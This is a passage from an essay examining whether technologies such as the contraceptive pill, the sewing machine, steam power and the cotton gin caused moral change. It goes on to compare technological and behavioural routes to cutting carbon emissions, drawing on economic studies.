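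Myers studied the laws most thoroughly, so her conclusion should probably carry the most weight on early marriage and motherhood in America. It does not show that the pill was unimportant. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, notes that contraception affects births less when abortion is available. It adds that a girl who knows she can choose when to have children may make more ambitious plans, even before she needs contraception.

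Whichever of them is right, much of the change depended on changes in the law. The pill had been on sale for about ten years before most single women of 18 could legally get it. These studies measure marriages, births and jobs, which are evidence about women's roles but only indirect evidence about moral beliefs.

### Dutch doctors and pharmacists

The effects of the pill are easier to separate from those of abortion in the Netherlands, where abortion became legal only 14 years after young women gained access to the pill. *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access* (Marie and Zwiers, 2023) describes how nervous the country was about the pill at first. From 1963, pharmacies sold the Dutch version as a medicine for regulating periods, with temporary infertility as a side effect. The manufacturer paid nuns to pack it because it feared the work would corrupt ordinary factory workers.

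Women under 21 gained legal access to the pill in 1970. Because the law changed everywhere at once, Marie and Zwiers compared regions by the share of local votes that had gone to parties in favour of the pill. They also compared women who turned 21 just before the change with those who turned 21 just after it. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, young women who gained access were 12% less likely to become mothers before 21 and 28% more likely to complete the longest degrees, such as medicine.

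Liberal towns may have been changing faster than conservative ones for other reasons. But women also needed a doctor to prescribe the pill and a pharmacist to dispense it. Orthodox Protestant and Catholic doctors were only about a third as likely as others to prescribe it, and some liberal towns happened to have many of them. Where enough of the local doctors and pharmacists belonged to these churches, legal access made no difference to women's lives.

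This is good evidence that the pill itself mattered, though it does not entirely rule out abortion as an explanation. Dutch clinics openly performed abortions from the early 1970s despite the law, and a doctor who would not prescribe the pill was probably also unwilling to refer patients to these clinics.

### One machine, opposite effects

In 1860 the *New York Times* called the sewing machine "the only invention that can be claimed chiefly for women's benefit". *Liberation Technology* (Ager and Coluccia, 2026) examines which women benefited and how. Ager and Coluccia followed about 100,000 women from Massachusetts through the censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880. They measured a town's exposure to sewing machines in factories by the share of its workers who were already in trades that would later adopt the machines, and its exposure to machines at home by the year its first sewing-machine shop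 opened.

| | Machines in local factories | Machines for sale to households |
|---|---|---|
| Women from poorer families | More paid work, less marriage, fewer children | More paid work, fewer children |
| Women from wealthier families | Almost no effect | Less paid work, more marriage, more children |

Once there were new factory jobs, poorer women gave up more income by staying at home with children, and a sewing machine at home left them more time to earn money. Wealthier women also saved time, but respectable families thought it shameful for a woman to work for pay. They seem to have spent the time on their families, and perhaps on women's clubs, which were more common in towns with a sewing-machine shop. Existing norms limited how each group could use the time it saved, so the machine weakened traditional roles among the poor and strengthened them among the rich.

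Ager and Coluccia found that towns with and without shops had followed similar trends before the shops opened, which makes it less likely that shopkeepers opened them in towns where women's lives were already changing. Census records do not show whether the women's views about work and marriage changed too.

### Cause, help or coincidence

A technology causes a moral change if it starts the change and people would otherwise have carried on as before. It enables the change if people had other reasons to want it but could not easily achieve it without the technology. It accompanies the change if the change would have happened anyway. The plough comes closest to being a cause, since farmers presumably adopted it to grow more food, not to keep women at home. The pill mostly enabled changes that many women already wanted, and pistols may only have accompanied the end of duelling.

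Moral beliefs also influenced the development of the pill. Margaret Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921 because she wanted women to control their own fertility. In the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for research that led to the pill. So a moral reformer can sometimes make progress by funding an invention. But Sanger's success is a famous case, and Hopster and colleagues don't claim that most such attempts work as intended.

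Technology can also strengthen a bad practice. In ploughing societies, a bride's parents were more likely to have to pay a dowry. According to Alesina and his colleagues, this made families value daughters less and spend less on them, and contributed to higher death rates among women than among men. Danaher and Sætra give a more recent example. A girl in a strict religious community could once break the rules in private with her friends, but now any of their phones could record her.

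Even when people sincerely change their moral beliefs, the new beliefs may be no better than the old ones. That people approve of a new arrangement is only weak evidence for it, because they may have learned their standards from living under it. Most people in ploughing societies probably thought it natural for women to stay at home. To call a change progress, we need a reason that doesn't depend on people having got used to it, such as that it gives women choices they wanted but didn't have. The pill does well on that test, though it has also left women with most of the responsibility for contraception and all of the side effects.

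### What survives of technological determinism

The same technology can affect beliefs and social roles differently in different places, and even among people in the same place. Japan and the United States had the same ventilators but disagreed about when a person is dead. Dutch women all had the same legal right to the pill, but it changed their lives in some towns and not in others. The sewing machine had opposite effects on women who lived in the same town. These differences are evidence against technological determinism, the view that a society's technology determines its culture, norms and beliefs. If that view were true, the same device should have much the same effect wherever people use it.

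The weaker claim that technology makes some norms easier to live by and others harder still holds. Danaher and Sætra quote the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who thinks technologies play an "active, though not a final, role" in morality. By some estimates, a woman who had regular sex without contraception had more than an 85% chance of becoming pregnant within a year, and effective contraception cut this to less than 5%. Someone campaigning for sexual freedom in 1860 would have been asking women to accept the higher risk. The pill removed one of the best reasons to reject sexual freedom, though campaigners still had to argue for it.

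Many of the practices that cause planetary problems are useful to the people who engage in them. A technology that offers these people an alternative is more promising than one expected to improve their values as a side effect. Relying on that side effect would be unwise, since it depends so much on laws, local beliefs and who can afford the technology. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that moral criticism of an established practice becomes much more effective once people can see a workable alternative that would not leave them much worse off. His main example is the abolition of slavery, where he thinks wage labour provided that alternative.

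## Did industrial technology bring about the abolition of slavery?

Pleasants' argument leaves open where the alternative to slavery came from. One popular answer is the steam engine. An extract from Andrew Nikiforuk's *The Energy of Slaves* on the books website 49th Shelf credits coal-fired engines with making abolition "not only economically possible but thinkable". Dave, the commenter who wrote about cheap Samaritans, believed something similar. The columnist Fournier, in *How industrialists put a stop to slavery*, even suspects that early industry inspired George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, though Fox died in 1691, some twenty years before anyone built a practical steam engine.

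### Timing, place and supporters

If steam ended slavery by replacing slaves, slavery should have ended only after machines could do the slaves' work, and first in the places that had the machines. Slave owners should also have been happy to switch to machines.

The timing does not support the idea that industrial technology brought about abolition. In the mid-1770s, Quakers began expelling members who traded in slaves, and the national campaign started in 1787. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed the law ending slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. James Watt's engines began to drive machinery only in the 1780s, and in 1800 water still supplied about 70% of British industrial power. *From water to steam* dates the cotton industry's switch to steam to the second quarter of the nineteenth century. In any case, none of these engines could cut sugar cane or pick cotton, and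 machines that picked cotton came into wide use only after the Second World War.

Steam engines were also mostly in a different place from the slaves, in British mines and mills rather than on Caribbean plantations. Cuba's planters did install steam-powered sugar mills, but slavery continued there until 1886. Planters also fought abolition for decades, which would be odd if they had found something cheaper than slave labor.

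In *Past connections and present similarities in slave ownership and fossil fuel usage*, the historian Mouhot (2010) accepts most of this but thinks steam mattered a great deal. He argues that once people had seen engines spin, pump and forge, they could imagine a future in which nobody had to be forced to do unpleasant work. Steam also powered the presses that printed millions of antislavery pamphlets in the 1830s, and better-fed people became less hardened to suffering.

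The pamphlets are well documented, but they came after the movement had begun. The argument about imagination is harder to test. Mouhot checked debates from the time and found that abolitionists don't seem to have argued that machines could replace slaves. He thinks they were vaguely aware of the idea, but Rönnbäck (2013) replies in *Slave ownership and fossil fuel usage* that nobody knows how widespread it was. Economic historians also dispute whether British workers' living standards rose much before about 1830.

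### Was slavery already failing?

The historian Eric Williams gave a different economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's first factories, which then outgrew the sugar trade. In his account, competition from producers such as Brazil cut the profits of British planters, who relied on tariffs that made sugar more expensive for everyone else, and manufacturers had less and less reason to accept those tariffs.

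Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had abolished a thriving business. British ships carried more than half of the Africans transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805 the British West Indies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Drescher's *Antislavery Debates* (2011) lists a few historians who still disagree.

Drescher seems to be right about profits, but part of Williams's argument still holds. Sugar could stay profitable while shrinking as a share of the British economy, so that fewer people depended on it. That helps explain why slavery had fewer defenders, but not why anyone attacked it.

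David Brion Davis explained abolition through the outlook of factory owners, who had risen by hiring people for wages and could present wage labour as freedom by condemning slavery. The potter Josiah Wedgwood, a famous abolitionist, ran his works like an autocrat. Davis believed the motive was mostly unconscious rather than a cynical attempt to protect profits, so it is almost impossible to test. Drescher put more weight on the craftsmen and other middling people who signed petitions in huge numbers. In 1788, about a fifth of Manchester's population signed one.

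### Twelve thousand petitions

Figueroa and Fouka tested the link between industry and abolition by locating 12,124 antislavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833 and matching them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales.

Nobody recorded how industrial each parish was in each year, so the study used two substitute measures. One was the share of the parish that lay over coal, multiplied by the amount of coal England burned that year. The other was the number of water mills the parish had in the fifteenth century, multiplied by an index of national industrial output. Old mills matter because early textile factories ran on water and needed people who could build and repair mills. Abolitionism can't have caused a parish to have coal or medieval mills.

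They then asked whether petitions increased more in parishes with coal or old mills as the country industrialised, much as the economists studying the pill compared changes between states. Petitions grew about 19% more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in those with none. When they controlled for geography, Quaker meeting houses and the number of gentry, the coal effect fell by a third and the mill effect by a fifth.

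Industrial parishes sent more petitions than other parishes for parliamentary reform and for the rights of Catholics and other religious minorities, but not in favour of slavery. This suggests that they were not simply sending more petitions about everything because their towns were growing.

As a further check, Figueroa and Fouka predicted the location of old mills from water flow and the slope of the land. The estimated effect of mills then became more than fifteen times as large. They suggest that mills built purely because the site was good were the ones that led to factories. They may be right, but such a large jump in the estimated effect makes it hard to trust any particular estimate of its size.

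The overall rise in petitioning is also much larger than these differences. Parliament received roughly a hundred petitions against the slave trade in 1788 and more than 5,000 against slavery in 1833. The method excludes, by design, whatever raised petitioning everywhere, so it can't measure how much of that fifty-fold rise was due to industry.

The case for steam is even weaker before 1807, when petitioners were attacking the slave trade. Coal had no statistically significant effect on petitions in that period, while old water mills strongly predicted them. This evidence is weak because there were few petitioning years, but if any machine helped to end the slave trade, it was probably the water wheel.

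### Manufacturers in Manchester and Parliament

A fire at Parliament in 1834 destroyed nearly all of the petitions. One survivor is a five-metre roll of parchment from Manchester, which 2,348 people signed in 1806. Local historians found occupations for 281 of them in trade directories. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43 signatures, just ahead of weavers, spinners and other textile workers with 42, although textile workers were far more numerous in the town. Manufacturers also tended to sign earlier. This may show keenness, since people usually had to go to an inn, shop or church to sign, but organisers may also have wanted prominent names at the top.

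The comparison with workers is weaker than it looks because trade directories mainly listed people with businesses. Many ordinary weavers are probably among the roughly 2,000 signatories whose occupations nobody could identify.

Figueroa and Fouka also looked at 3,463 men prominent enough to have an entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*. Of these, 162 belonged to the antislavery society founded in London in 1787. Quakers were the most likely to join, and nine of the society's twelve founders were Quakers. Manufacturers were the next most likely to join, and they gave the most money.

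The votes of 1833 show a similar pattern. Members of Parliament (MPs) were deciding how much to pay slave owners and how long freed people would have to keep working for them as "apprentices". Of the 25 industrialist MPs, 18 (72%) voted at least once for the terms better for the slaves, compared with 36% of other MPs. The gap was still 27 percentage points after allowing for party, religion, education and constituency. With only 25 industrialists, that gap amounts to about seven MPs, so the estimate is rough.

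Self-interest explains some of this. Only one of the 25 industrialists had links to slave ownership, compared with about 30% of merchants. But few aristocrats had such links either, and they were no keener on abolition than other MPs. To measure values, Figueroa and Fouka counted words in parliamentary speeches. They called a speech "universalist" if it used more words about harm and fairness, which can apply to anyone, than about loyalty and authority. Industrialists' speeches were more universalist than those of other MPs, even when slavery was not the subject, and aristocrats' speeches were less universalist. The difference for industrialists was not statistically significant among speeches in the same debate.

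### More influence for people who already objected

Figueroa and Fouka's explanation is that industry gave money and influence to people who already held universalist values and had little to lose from abolition. In their model, someone joins the campaign if:

increase in the chance of success × (value of abolition to them − slavery income they would lose) > cost of joining

The cost falls as more people join. The figures in the table are invented.

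| | Value of abolition | Income lost | Increase in chance of success | Expected gain | Cost of joining | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker | £500 | £0 | 2 points | £10 | £5 | Yes |
| Manufacturer, before getting rich | £100 | £0 | 2 points | £2 | £5 | No |
| Manufacturer, after getting rich | £100 | £0 | 8 points | £8 | £5 | Yes |
| Shopkeeper, once manufacturers have joined | £100 | £0 | 2 points | £2 | £1 | Yes |
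| Planter | £100 | £1,000 | 10 points | −£90 | £1 | No |

The manufacturer cares as much about abolition after getting rich as before. The shopkeeper joins only because the campaign has become respectable. So a society can turn against slavery quickly even if hardly anyone's values change. The planter in the table dislikes slavery as much as the manufacturer does but can't afford to end it. His case fits the speeches, in which slave owners sounded no less universalist than the average MP.

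The model depends on people with strong convictions going first, and industry did not produce those people. The model also doesn't explain why manufacturers were universalists, which Figueroa and Fouka say they cannot answer. Industrialisation was gradual, so it doesn't explain why the campaign took off when it did. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, stresses how unexpected it was that a small group of London activists in the late 1780s could start a mass movement within a few years. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Asterisk's interview with the historian Christopher Brown, attributes this partly to the cause's usefulness to very different groups, including devout Christians and people who wanted either to strengthen the British Empire or to attack it.

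### The cotton gin

While factories were enriching abolitionists in Manchester, the cotton gin was enriching slave owners in the American South. The kind of cotton that grew across most of the region had sticky seeds, and a worker took about a day to pick them out of one pound. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a gin that could clean about fifty pounds a day.

The cotton gin saved an enormous amount of labour, but it also greatly increased the demand for slaves. Cleaning had been the bottleneck. Once the gin sped it up, planters could sell as much cotton as they could grow and pick, and both tasks were still done by hand. British mills bought most of the crop. The number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, although Congress had banned the import of slaves from 1808. Owners and traders moved around a million people from the older slave states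 to the cotton lands, often separating families.

We would expect this opposite result from Figueroa and Fouka's mechanism, because the gin gave money and influence to people who had a great deal to lose from abolition. By 1860 the market value of American slaves was greater than the total investment in the country's railways and factories. The British and American machines belonged to the same industry. Of the Manchester manufacturers who signed the 1806 petition, 72% were in textiles, and many of their mills probably spun cotton that slaves had picked.

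### Laws, money and warships

Slavery ended only where people acted to end it. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, slaves ended it themselves in a revolt that began in 1791, without any help from industry. Revolts in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 added to the pressure on the British Parliament to act.

Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of Britain's national income, and gave the slaves nothing. The government finished repaying the money it borrowed for this only in 2015. The navy spent decades chasing slave ships, seizing about 1,600 of them and freeing some 150,000 people. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the whole effort, including lost trade and higher sugar prices, cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. None of this would have been necessary if machines had made slavery unprofitable.

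In the United States, abolition took a civil war that killed over 600,000 soldiers. Mouhot points out that the North won partly because it had more factories and railways. This is probably industry's most direct contribution to abolition anywhere, but it consisted of helping one side win a war that the cotton gin had helped make necessary.

Employers also continued to coerce workers after industrialisation. Until 1875, a British worker who left a job before the contract ended could go to prison. Rönnbäck argues that land explains forced labour better than energy does. Where land is free, workers can start their own farms, so a landlord would have to offer wages so high that no profit is left, which creates a strong incentive to use force. Where all the land is taken, poor people have to accept low wages. England was short of land, and therefore of firewood, so it had reasons to adopt both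 wage labour and coal even if neither caused the other.

Events in the Caribbean after emancipation support this. On crowded Barbados, where planters owned nearly all the land, most freed people had to keep working for them. Trinidad and British Guiana had plenty of empty land, and many freed people there left the plantations. Planters replaced them with workers from India, whose contracts bound them for years and made it a crime to stop work.

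### Do richer, better-equipped societies become more moral?

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer defends the much broader claim that social change tends towards moral improvement. He thinks philosophers overrate arguments as a cause of this improvement and neglect three material causes: new sources of energy, larger groups and new technology.

The historian Ian Morris argues that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values. Foragers value equality but tolerate violence. Farmers accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence. Societies that burn fossil fuels favour equality and tolerate very little violence. As groups grow, people have to find ways to cooperate with strangers. Technology can also remove a reason for doing harm, as when better farming reduces the need to conquer land.

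Over thousands of years, industrial technology and the abolition of slavery do seem roughly correlated. Slavery was common in farming societies, and every government now at least claims to oppose it. But a correlation over so long a period can include large reversals. Slavery in the American South grew for nearly seventy years because Britain was industrialising. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were both industrial, and each put millions of people into forced labour. Mouhot cites historians who attribute the German case partly to a shortage of energy, but the Soviet Union had plenty of coal and oil. Rönnbäck compared estimates of modern slavery in 83 countries and found no sign that it was more common where energy was scarce. It was more common where people were poorer, less educated and shorter-lived, though the estimates are little better than guesses.

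Sauer accepts that these causes are ambiguous. He notes that farming allowed early states to seize grain and force people into servitude, and that some places have only recently regained the leisure and well-being of the hunter-gatherers before them. Based on the last two centuries, an optimist can reasonably expect industrial societies to keep their laws against slavery. But to predict what a particular invention will do in the next thirty years, it is more useful to ask who will profit from it.

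### Engines meant to free slaves

A few people tried to end slavery with machines. In 1789 an acquaintance of the abolitionist William Wilberforce proposed that supporters pool their money to buy steam engines to replace slaves. According to Mouhot, manufacturers who opposed slavery later supplied engines to West Indian sugar plantations, also hoping to replace slaves. A steam-powered mill needed fewer people than one driven by animals, and observers reported that slaves in some colonies had almost stopped working at night, partly because of the engines.

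The engine only crushed the cane, so planters still needed slaves in the fields. Suppose, with invented figures, that producing 100 tonnes of sugar takes 60 slaves in the fields and 40 at the mill, and that an engine cuts the 40 to 10. The planter now needs 70 slaves instead of 100 for the same output. But the engine also makes sugar cheaper to produce, and if sales double, he needs 140. Each slave also produces 43% more sugar than before, so the planter has more to lose from abolition. Something like this seems to have happened in Cuba.

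In the late 1830s, the American abolitionist David Lee Child set up a factory in Massachusetts to make sugar from beets, which free farmers could grow in a cold climate. This was a better design than making one part of the plantation more efficient, because it would have replaced the whole plantation. The business failed within a few years because the process was still too expensive. Beets supplied more than half of the world's sugar by the end of the century, but by then Cuba and Brazil had abolished slavery.

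These attempts failed, but their backers could have worked out in advance whether a machine would replace the forced labour or make it more valuable. Nobody planned the moral effects of the cotton mill, which enriched abolitionists in Lancashire but also made slavery more profitable in Mississippi. A reformer in 1780 could not have known which effect would be larger.

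## Which route has done more to cut greenhouse gas emissions?

Researchers count carbon dioxide emissions every year, which nobody can do for the moral effects of the cotton mill. Researchers can also split total emissions into parts, which makes it easier to see what each route could contribute.

### The Kaya identity

The usual way to split emissions is the Kaya identity, which the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya proposed around 1990:

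emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

The equation is always true, because population, income and energy cancel out and leave emissions on both sides. It covers carbon dioxide from energy use but not deforestation or methane from cattle.

Laws can affect all four factors. Engineers work on the last two. An efficient motor does the same job with less energy, and a solar panel supplies energy with almost no emissions. People who change how they live mainly affect the first three, by having fewer children, earning and buying less, or spending on something that uses little energy, such as a concert instead of a flight.

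Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 90% over 25 years while its population stays constant and its income grows by 2% a year. Income rises 1.64-fold (1.02²⁵), so emissions per unit of income (the last two factors combined) must fall to 0.10 ÷ 1.64, or about 6% of today's level. The table compares this with slower growth.

| Income growth per year | Income after 25 years (today = 1) | Emissions per unit of income must fall to | Fall needed every year |
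|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.64 | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 10% | 8.8% |
| −1% | 0.78 | 12.9% | 7.9% |

Giving up all growth for 25 years would make the engineers' job easier, but they would still have most of it to do. To do the whole job through lower incomes alone, people would have to become 90% poorer.

The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that energy-related emissions rose by 0.4% in 2025 while the world economy grew by 3.1%. Emissions per unit of income therefore fell by about 2.6%, a quarter of the pace in the first row of the table.

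### What cheap clean energy has achieved

Solar electricity cost 89% less in 2025 than in 2010, and onshore wind 71% less, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants in the same market (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). The price of battery packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF. Prices rose in 2026, which Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes to trade disruption and soaring demand for storage.

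Batteries let solar farms sell power after dark. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that the best sites with both solar panels and batteries can now supply electricity around the clock for less than $85 per megawatt-hour. That is nearly twice the average cost of solar power without storage, but less than the cost of power from new gas plants in countries where gas is expensive.

People now use solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars on a large scale. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar generation grew more than tenfold between 2015 and 2025, and that solar and wind together met 99% of the growth in electricity demand in 2025. A quarter of new cars sold that year were electric, and the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) projects that the share will reach 28% in 2026.

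It is too early to say that emissions have peaked. Global Carbon Budget projects that fossil emissions will fall 0.4% in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Most of the projected fall comes from oil, after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, while emissions from coal are still rising slightly. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, will probably set a record. But the total has grown by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before.

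The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz and the energy scholar Vaclav Smil argue that the world has added clean energy on top of fossil fuels instead of replacing them. The totals support them. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* reports that wind and solar grew fivefold over the past decade, but coal also grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%.

Hausfather (2026) replies in *What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?* that the right comparison is with a world that had never built wind and solar power. He held each country's wind and solar power at its 2005 level and filled the gap with that country's own mix of coal, gas and oil. Power stations would have emitted 16.9 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 13.2 billion. The difference of 3.7 billion tonnes is about ten times what household programmes, including paid ones, might save if governments ran them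 worldwide.

Hausfather assumes that people would have used just as much electricity without wind and solar. He cites a 2024 study by Brantley Liddle, who found that wind and solar had replaced coal and oil power almost one for one. The sociologist Richard York found in 2012 that, over the previous fifty years, each unit of electricity from non-fossil sources had displaced less than a tenth of a unit from fossil fuels. If that were true of wind and solar, they would have avoided less than 0.4 billion tonnes in 2025. But York's data mostly concern dams and nuclear plants, so Liddle's result is more relevant. Cheap solar power has probably caused some of the growth in demand, though, so Hausfather's figure of 3.7 billion tonnes may be a little high.

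### The year people stayed at home

The closest thing to a worldwide test of living differently came in 2020, when governments responded to Covid-19 by closing offices, schools and borders. In early April, daily emissions were about 17% below their 2019 average. Emissions for the whole year fell by roughly 5%, the largest fall in tonnes ever recorded. They recovered almost completely in 2021, and by 2025 energy-related emissions were 5% above their 2019 level.

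The 2020 lockdowns seem to have cut emissions mainly by making people poorer. Emissions fell by about 5% that year, but the world economy shrank by about 3%, so emissions per unit of income fell by only about 2%, no faster than in 2025. Most emissions continued because power stations, steelworks and boilers kept running while people stayed at home. Even a 5% fall every year for 25 years would cut emissions by only 72%.

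These restrictions were a poor test of voluntary change. A campaign could not expect such a large response, because police enforced many of the rules on people who would have ignored an appeal. But nobody chose the restrictions to cut emissions, so they stopped people from visiting their grandparents and did nothing to replace gas boilers. A population that wanted to cut emissions could choose less painful changes that reduced them more, and with a few years' notice it could build cycle lanes and railways to make those changes easier.

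Fossil-fuel power generation fell by 0.2% in 2025, without lockdowns. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* reports Ember's view that this was the first such fall caused by the growth of clean power rather than by an economic crisis or other one-off event. The fall was tiny, but the solar farms that helped cause it will still be there next year.

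### The case for using less

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, assessed demand-side measures in its 2022 report on cutting emissions. It estimated that these measures could reduce emissions in the sectors where people use energy and materials by 40–70% by 2050, compared with emissions under the policies governments had announced by 2020. It divided the measures into social choices, infrastructure and technology.

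| Sector | Possible cut by 2050 | Social choice | Infrastructure | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 44% | Changing diets, wasting less | Shops and canteens that guide choices | No separate estimate |
| Land transport | 67% | Walking, cycling, working from home | Public transport, compact cities | Electric and more efficient vehicles |
| Buildings | 66% | Saving energy at home | Better planning, less floor space per person | Insulation, efficient appliances, renewable energy |
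| Industry | 29% | Keeping products for longer | Networks for repair and recycling | Materials made with fewer emissions |

Technology accounts for the largest part of the possible cut in transport and buildings. A commuter who replaces a petrol car with an electric one contributes to the 67% even if they drive as much as before. Food is the only sector where most of the cut depends on what people choose to do. The 40–70% is therefore not an estimate of what persuasion could achieve. It also assumes near-universal adoption, so it is not an IPCC forecast. The same report concluded that individual behaviour change is insufficient unless infrastructure and culture change with it.

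Restraint by the rich could still achieve a lot. The IPCC estimated that the 10% of households with the highest emissions per person account for 34–45% of all household emissions. A frequent flyer can avoid tonnes of emissions by flying less, far more than a poor farmer could cut.

Lower demand would also allow clean energy to replace fossil fuels faster. According to Ember, electricity demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours in 2025 and clean generation by 887, so fossil generation fell by only 38. If demand had stayed flat, the same new solar farms and wind turbines would have cut fossil generation by about 5%. Researchers quoted in the University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* warn that demand could soon grow faster than clean generation again.

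This seems to be the best argument for the demand side, but holding demand flat would be hard. Hausfather notes that emerging and developing countries accounted for about 80% of the growth in 2025. Families in hot countries buying their first air conditioner have a good reason to use more power. Some of the growth comes from electric cars, which use more electricity but less oil.

### How governments created the markets

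Government policy, as well as engineering, drove down solar prices. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the market price of electricity. German households paid for this through a surcharge on their bills. Demand for panels soared, and Chinese manufacturers built huge factories to supply it.

Manufacturers get better at making solar panels as they make more of them. The price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled, so three doublings roughly halve it. The first doublings take relatively few panels because the total is still small, which is how one medium-sized country could help lower the price for everybody. Solar panels became 97% cheaper between 1980 and 2012. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60% of that fall to private research,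 larger factories and manufacturing experience, all of which a bigger market encourages.

Environmental attitudes mattered at the start of this process. The Greens, who pushed for the law, entered Germany's government in 1998 with only 6.7% of the vote. Their voters thus helped make solar panels cheap enough to attract buyers who may not care about the environment. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because its grid electricity was expensive and unreliable.

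Electric car sales still depend on policy in many countries. The IEA reports that European sales rose by more than 30% in 2025 after the European Union tightened its limits on carbon dioxide emissions from cars. American sales dropped at the end of the year when tax credits ended, and growth slowed in China partly because the government paused a trade-in scheme. China may need such schemes less in future, since 70% of the battery-electric cars sold there in 2025 were already cheaper than the average conventional car.

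A carbon price charges polluters for each tonne they emit, either through a tax or by making them buy permits. Like a fine on villagers who overgraze a pasture, it gives selfish people a reason to stop. It encourages people to use less energy and switch to cleaner sources, and lets them find the cheapest way to cut emissions. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that the schemes had cut emissions by 5–21%, or 4–15% after correcting for publication bias. These are large effects for a single policy, especially as many of the prices were low.

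Britain added a tax on carbon from power stations in 2013, when coal supplied more than a third of its electricity. Its last coal power station closed in 2024. The tax worked quickly because generators could switch to gas plants they already had. Steelmakers have fewer alternatives, but the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) describes European-led carbon pricing, which China and India are increasingly copying, as the basis for cleaner heavy industry.

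Voters dislike carbon prices much more than subsidies, because they can see what a carbon price costs them. Canada returned most of the money from its consumer carbon charge to households, but the government still scrapped the charge in 2025 after years of attacks. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues had found that many Canadians did not know they were getting a rebate or badly underestimated its size.

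### When efficiency leads people to use more

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more jobs. Economists call this effect rebound and measure it as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. If a new engine should save 20% of a car's fuel but the owner drives more and saves only 15%, the rebound is 25%.

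Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender estimated that the long-run rebound for cars in the United States averaged about 22% between 1966 and 2001. It had fallen to about 11% by the end of that period, probably because drivers had grown richer and worried less about the cost of fuel. Estimates for heating and other household uses are mostly below 30%.

These figures leave out what people do with the money they save and how cheaper energy services affect the whole economy. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of these wider effects in 2021 and concluded that they may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. These estimates rely heavily on economic models, so they are much less certain than the estimates for cars.

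Mexico is a discouraging example. From 2009, its government helped people replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler found that households with a new refrigerator cut their electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what planners had predicted, while those with a new air conditioner used more than before. Not all of the shortfall was rebound, since some of the new refrigerators were larger.

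Persuasion has rebound effects too. Someone who walks to work saves money on petrol and may spend it on a flight. Angela Druckman and colleagues estimated in 2011 that if British households turned down the heating, walked short trips instead of driving and threw away less food, spending the savings in the usual way would cancel about 34% of the reduction in emissions.

Rebound matters much less for clean energy than for efficiency. If someone who charges an electric car with solar power drives 20% more, the extra trips cause hardly any emissions. A carbon price also limits rebound, because it keeps polluting energy expensive even when machines need less of it.

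### Promises of a later fix

Two proposed technical fixes would deal with carbon dioxide after people emit it. Carbon removal takes it out of the air. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that spraying could lower temperatures quickly but might considerably damage regional climates. It would also leave the carbon dioxide in place, so temperatures would rise rapidly if the spraying stopped.

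According to Global Carbon Budget, carbon removal by methods other than tree planting and similar approaches currently offsets less than 30 minutes' worth of each year's fossil emissions. The prospect of removing carbon later may still persuade people to do less now.

Experiments provide only weak evidence that the prospect of geoengineering or carbon removal makes people less willing to cut emissions. When Christine Merk and colleagues offered carbon offsets to more than 650 people in Germany, those who had learned about solar geoengineering did not buy fewer, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the problem was serious. In an American study by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, reading about carbon removal made people feel slightly less threatened by climate change, which slightly reduced their support for cutting emissions. Talbot Andrews and colleagues ran a game in which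 groups had to pay to prevent a simulated disaster. Players kept contributing after a "policymaker" used geoengineering, but the policymakers had expected them to contribute less and often refused to use it for that reason, which left everyone worse off.

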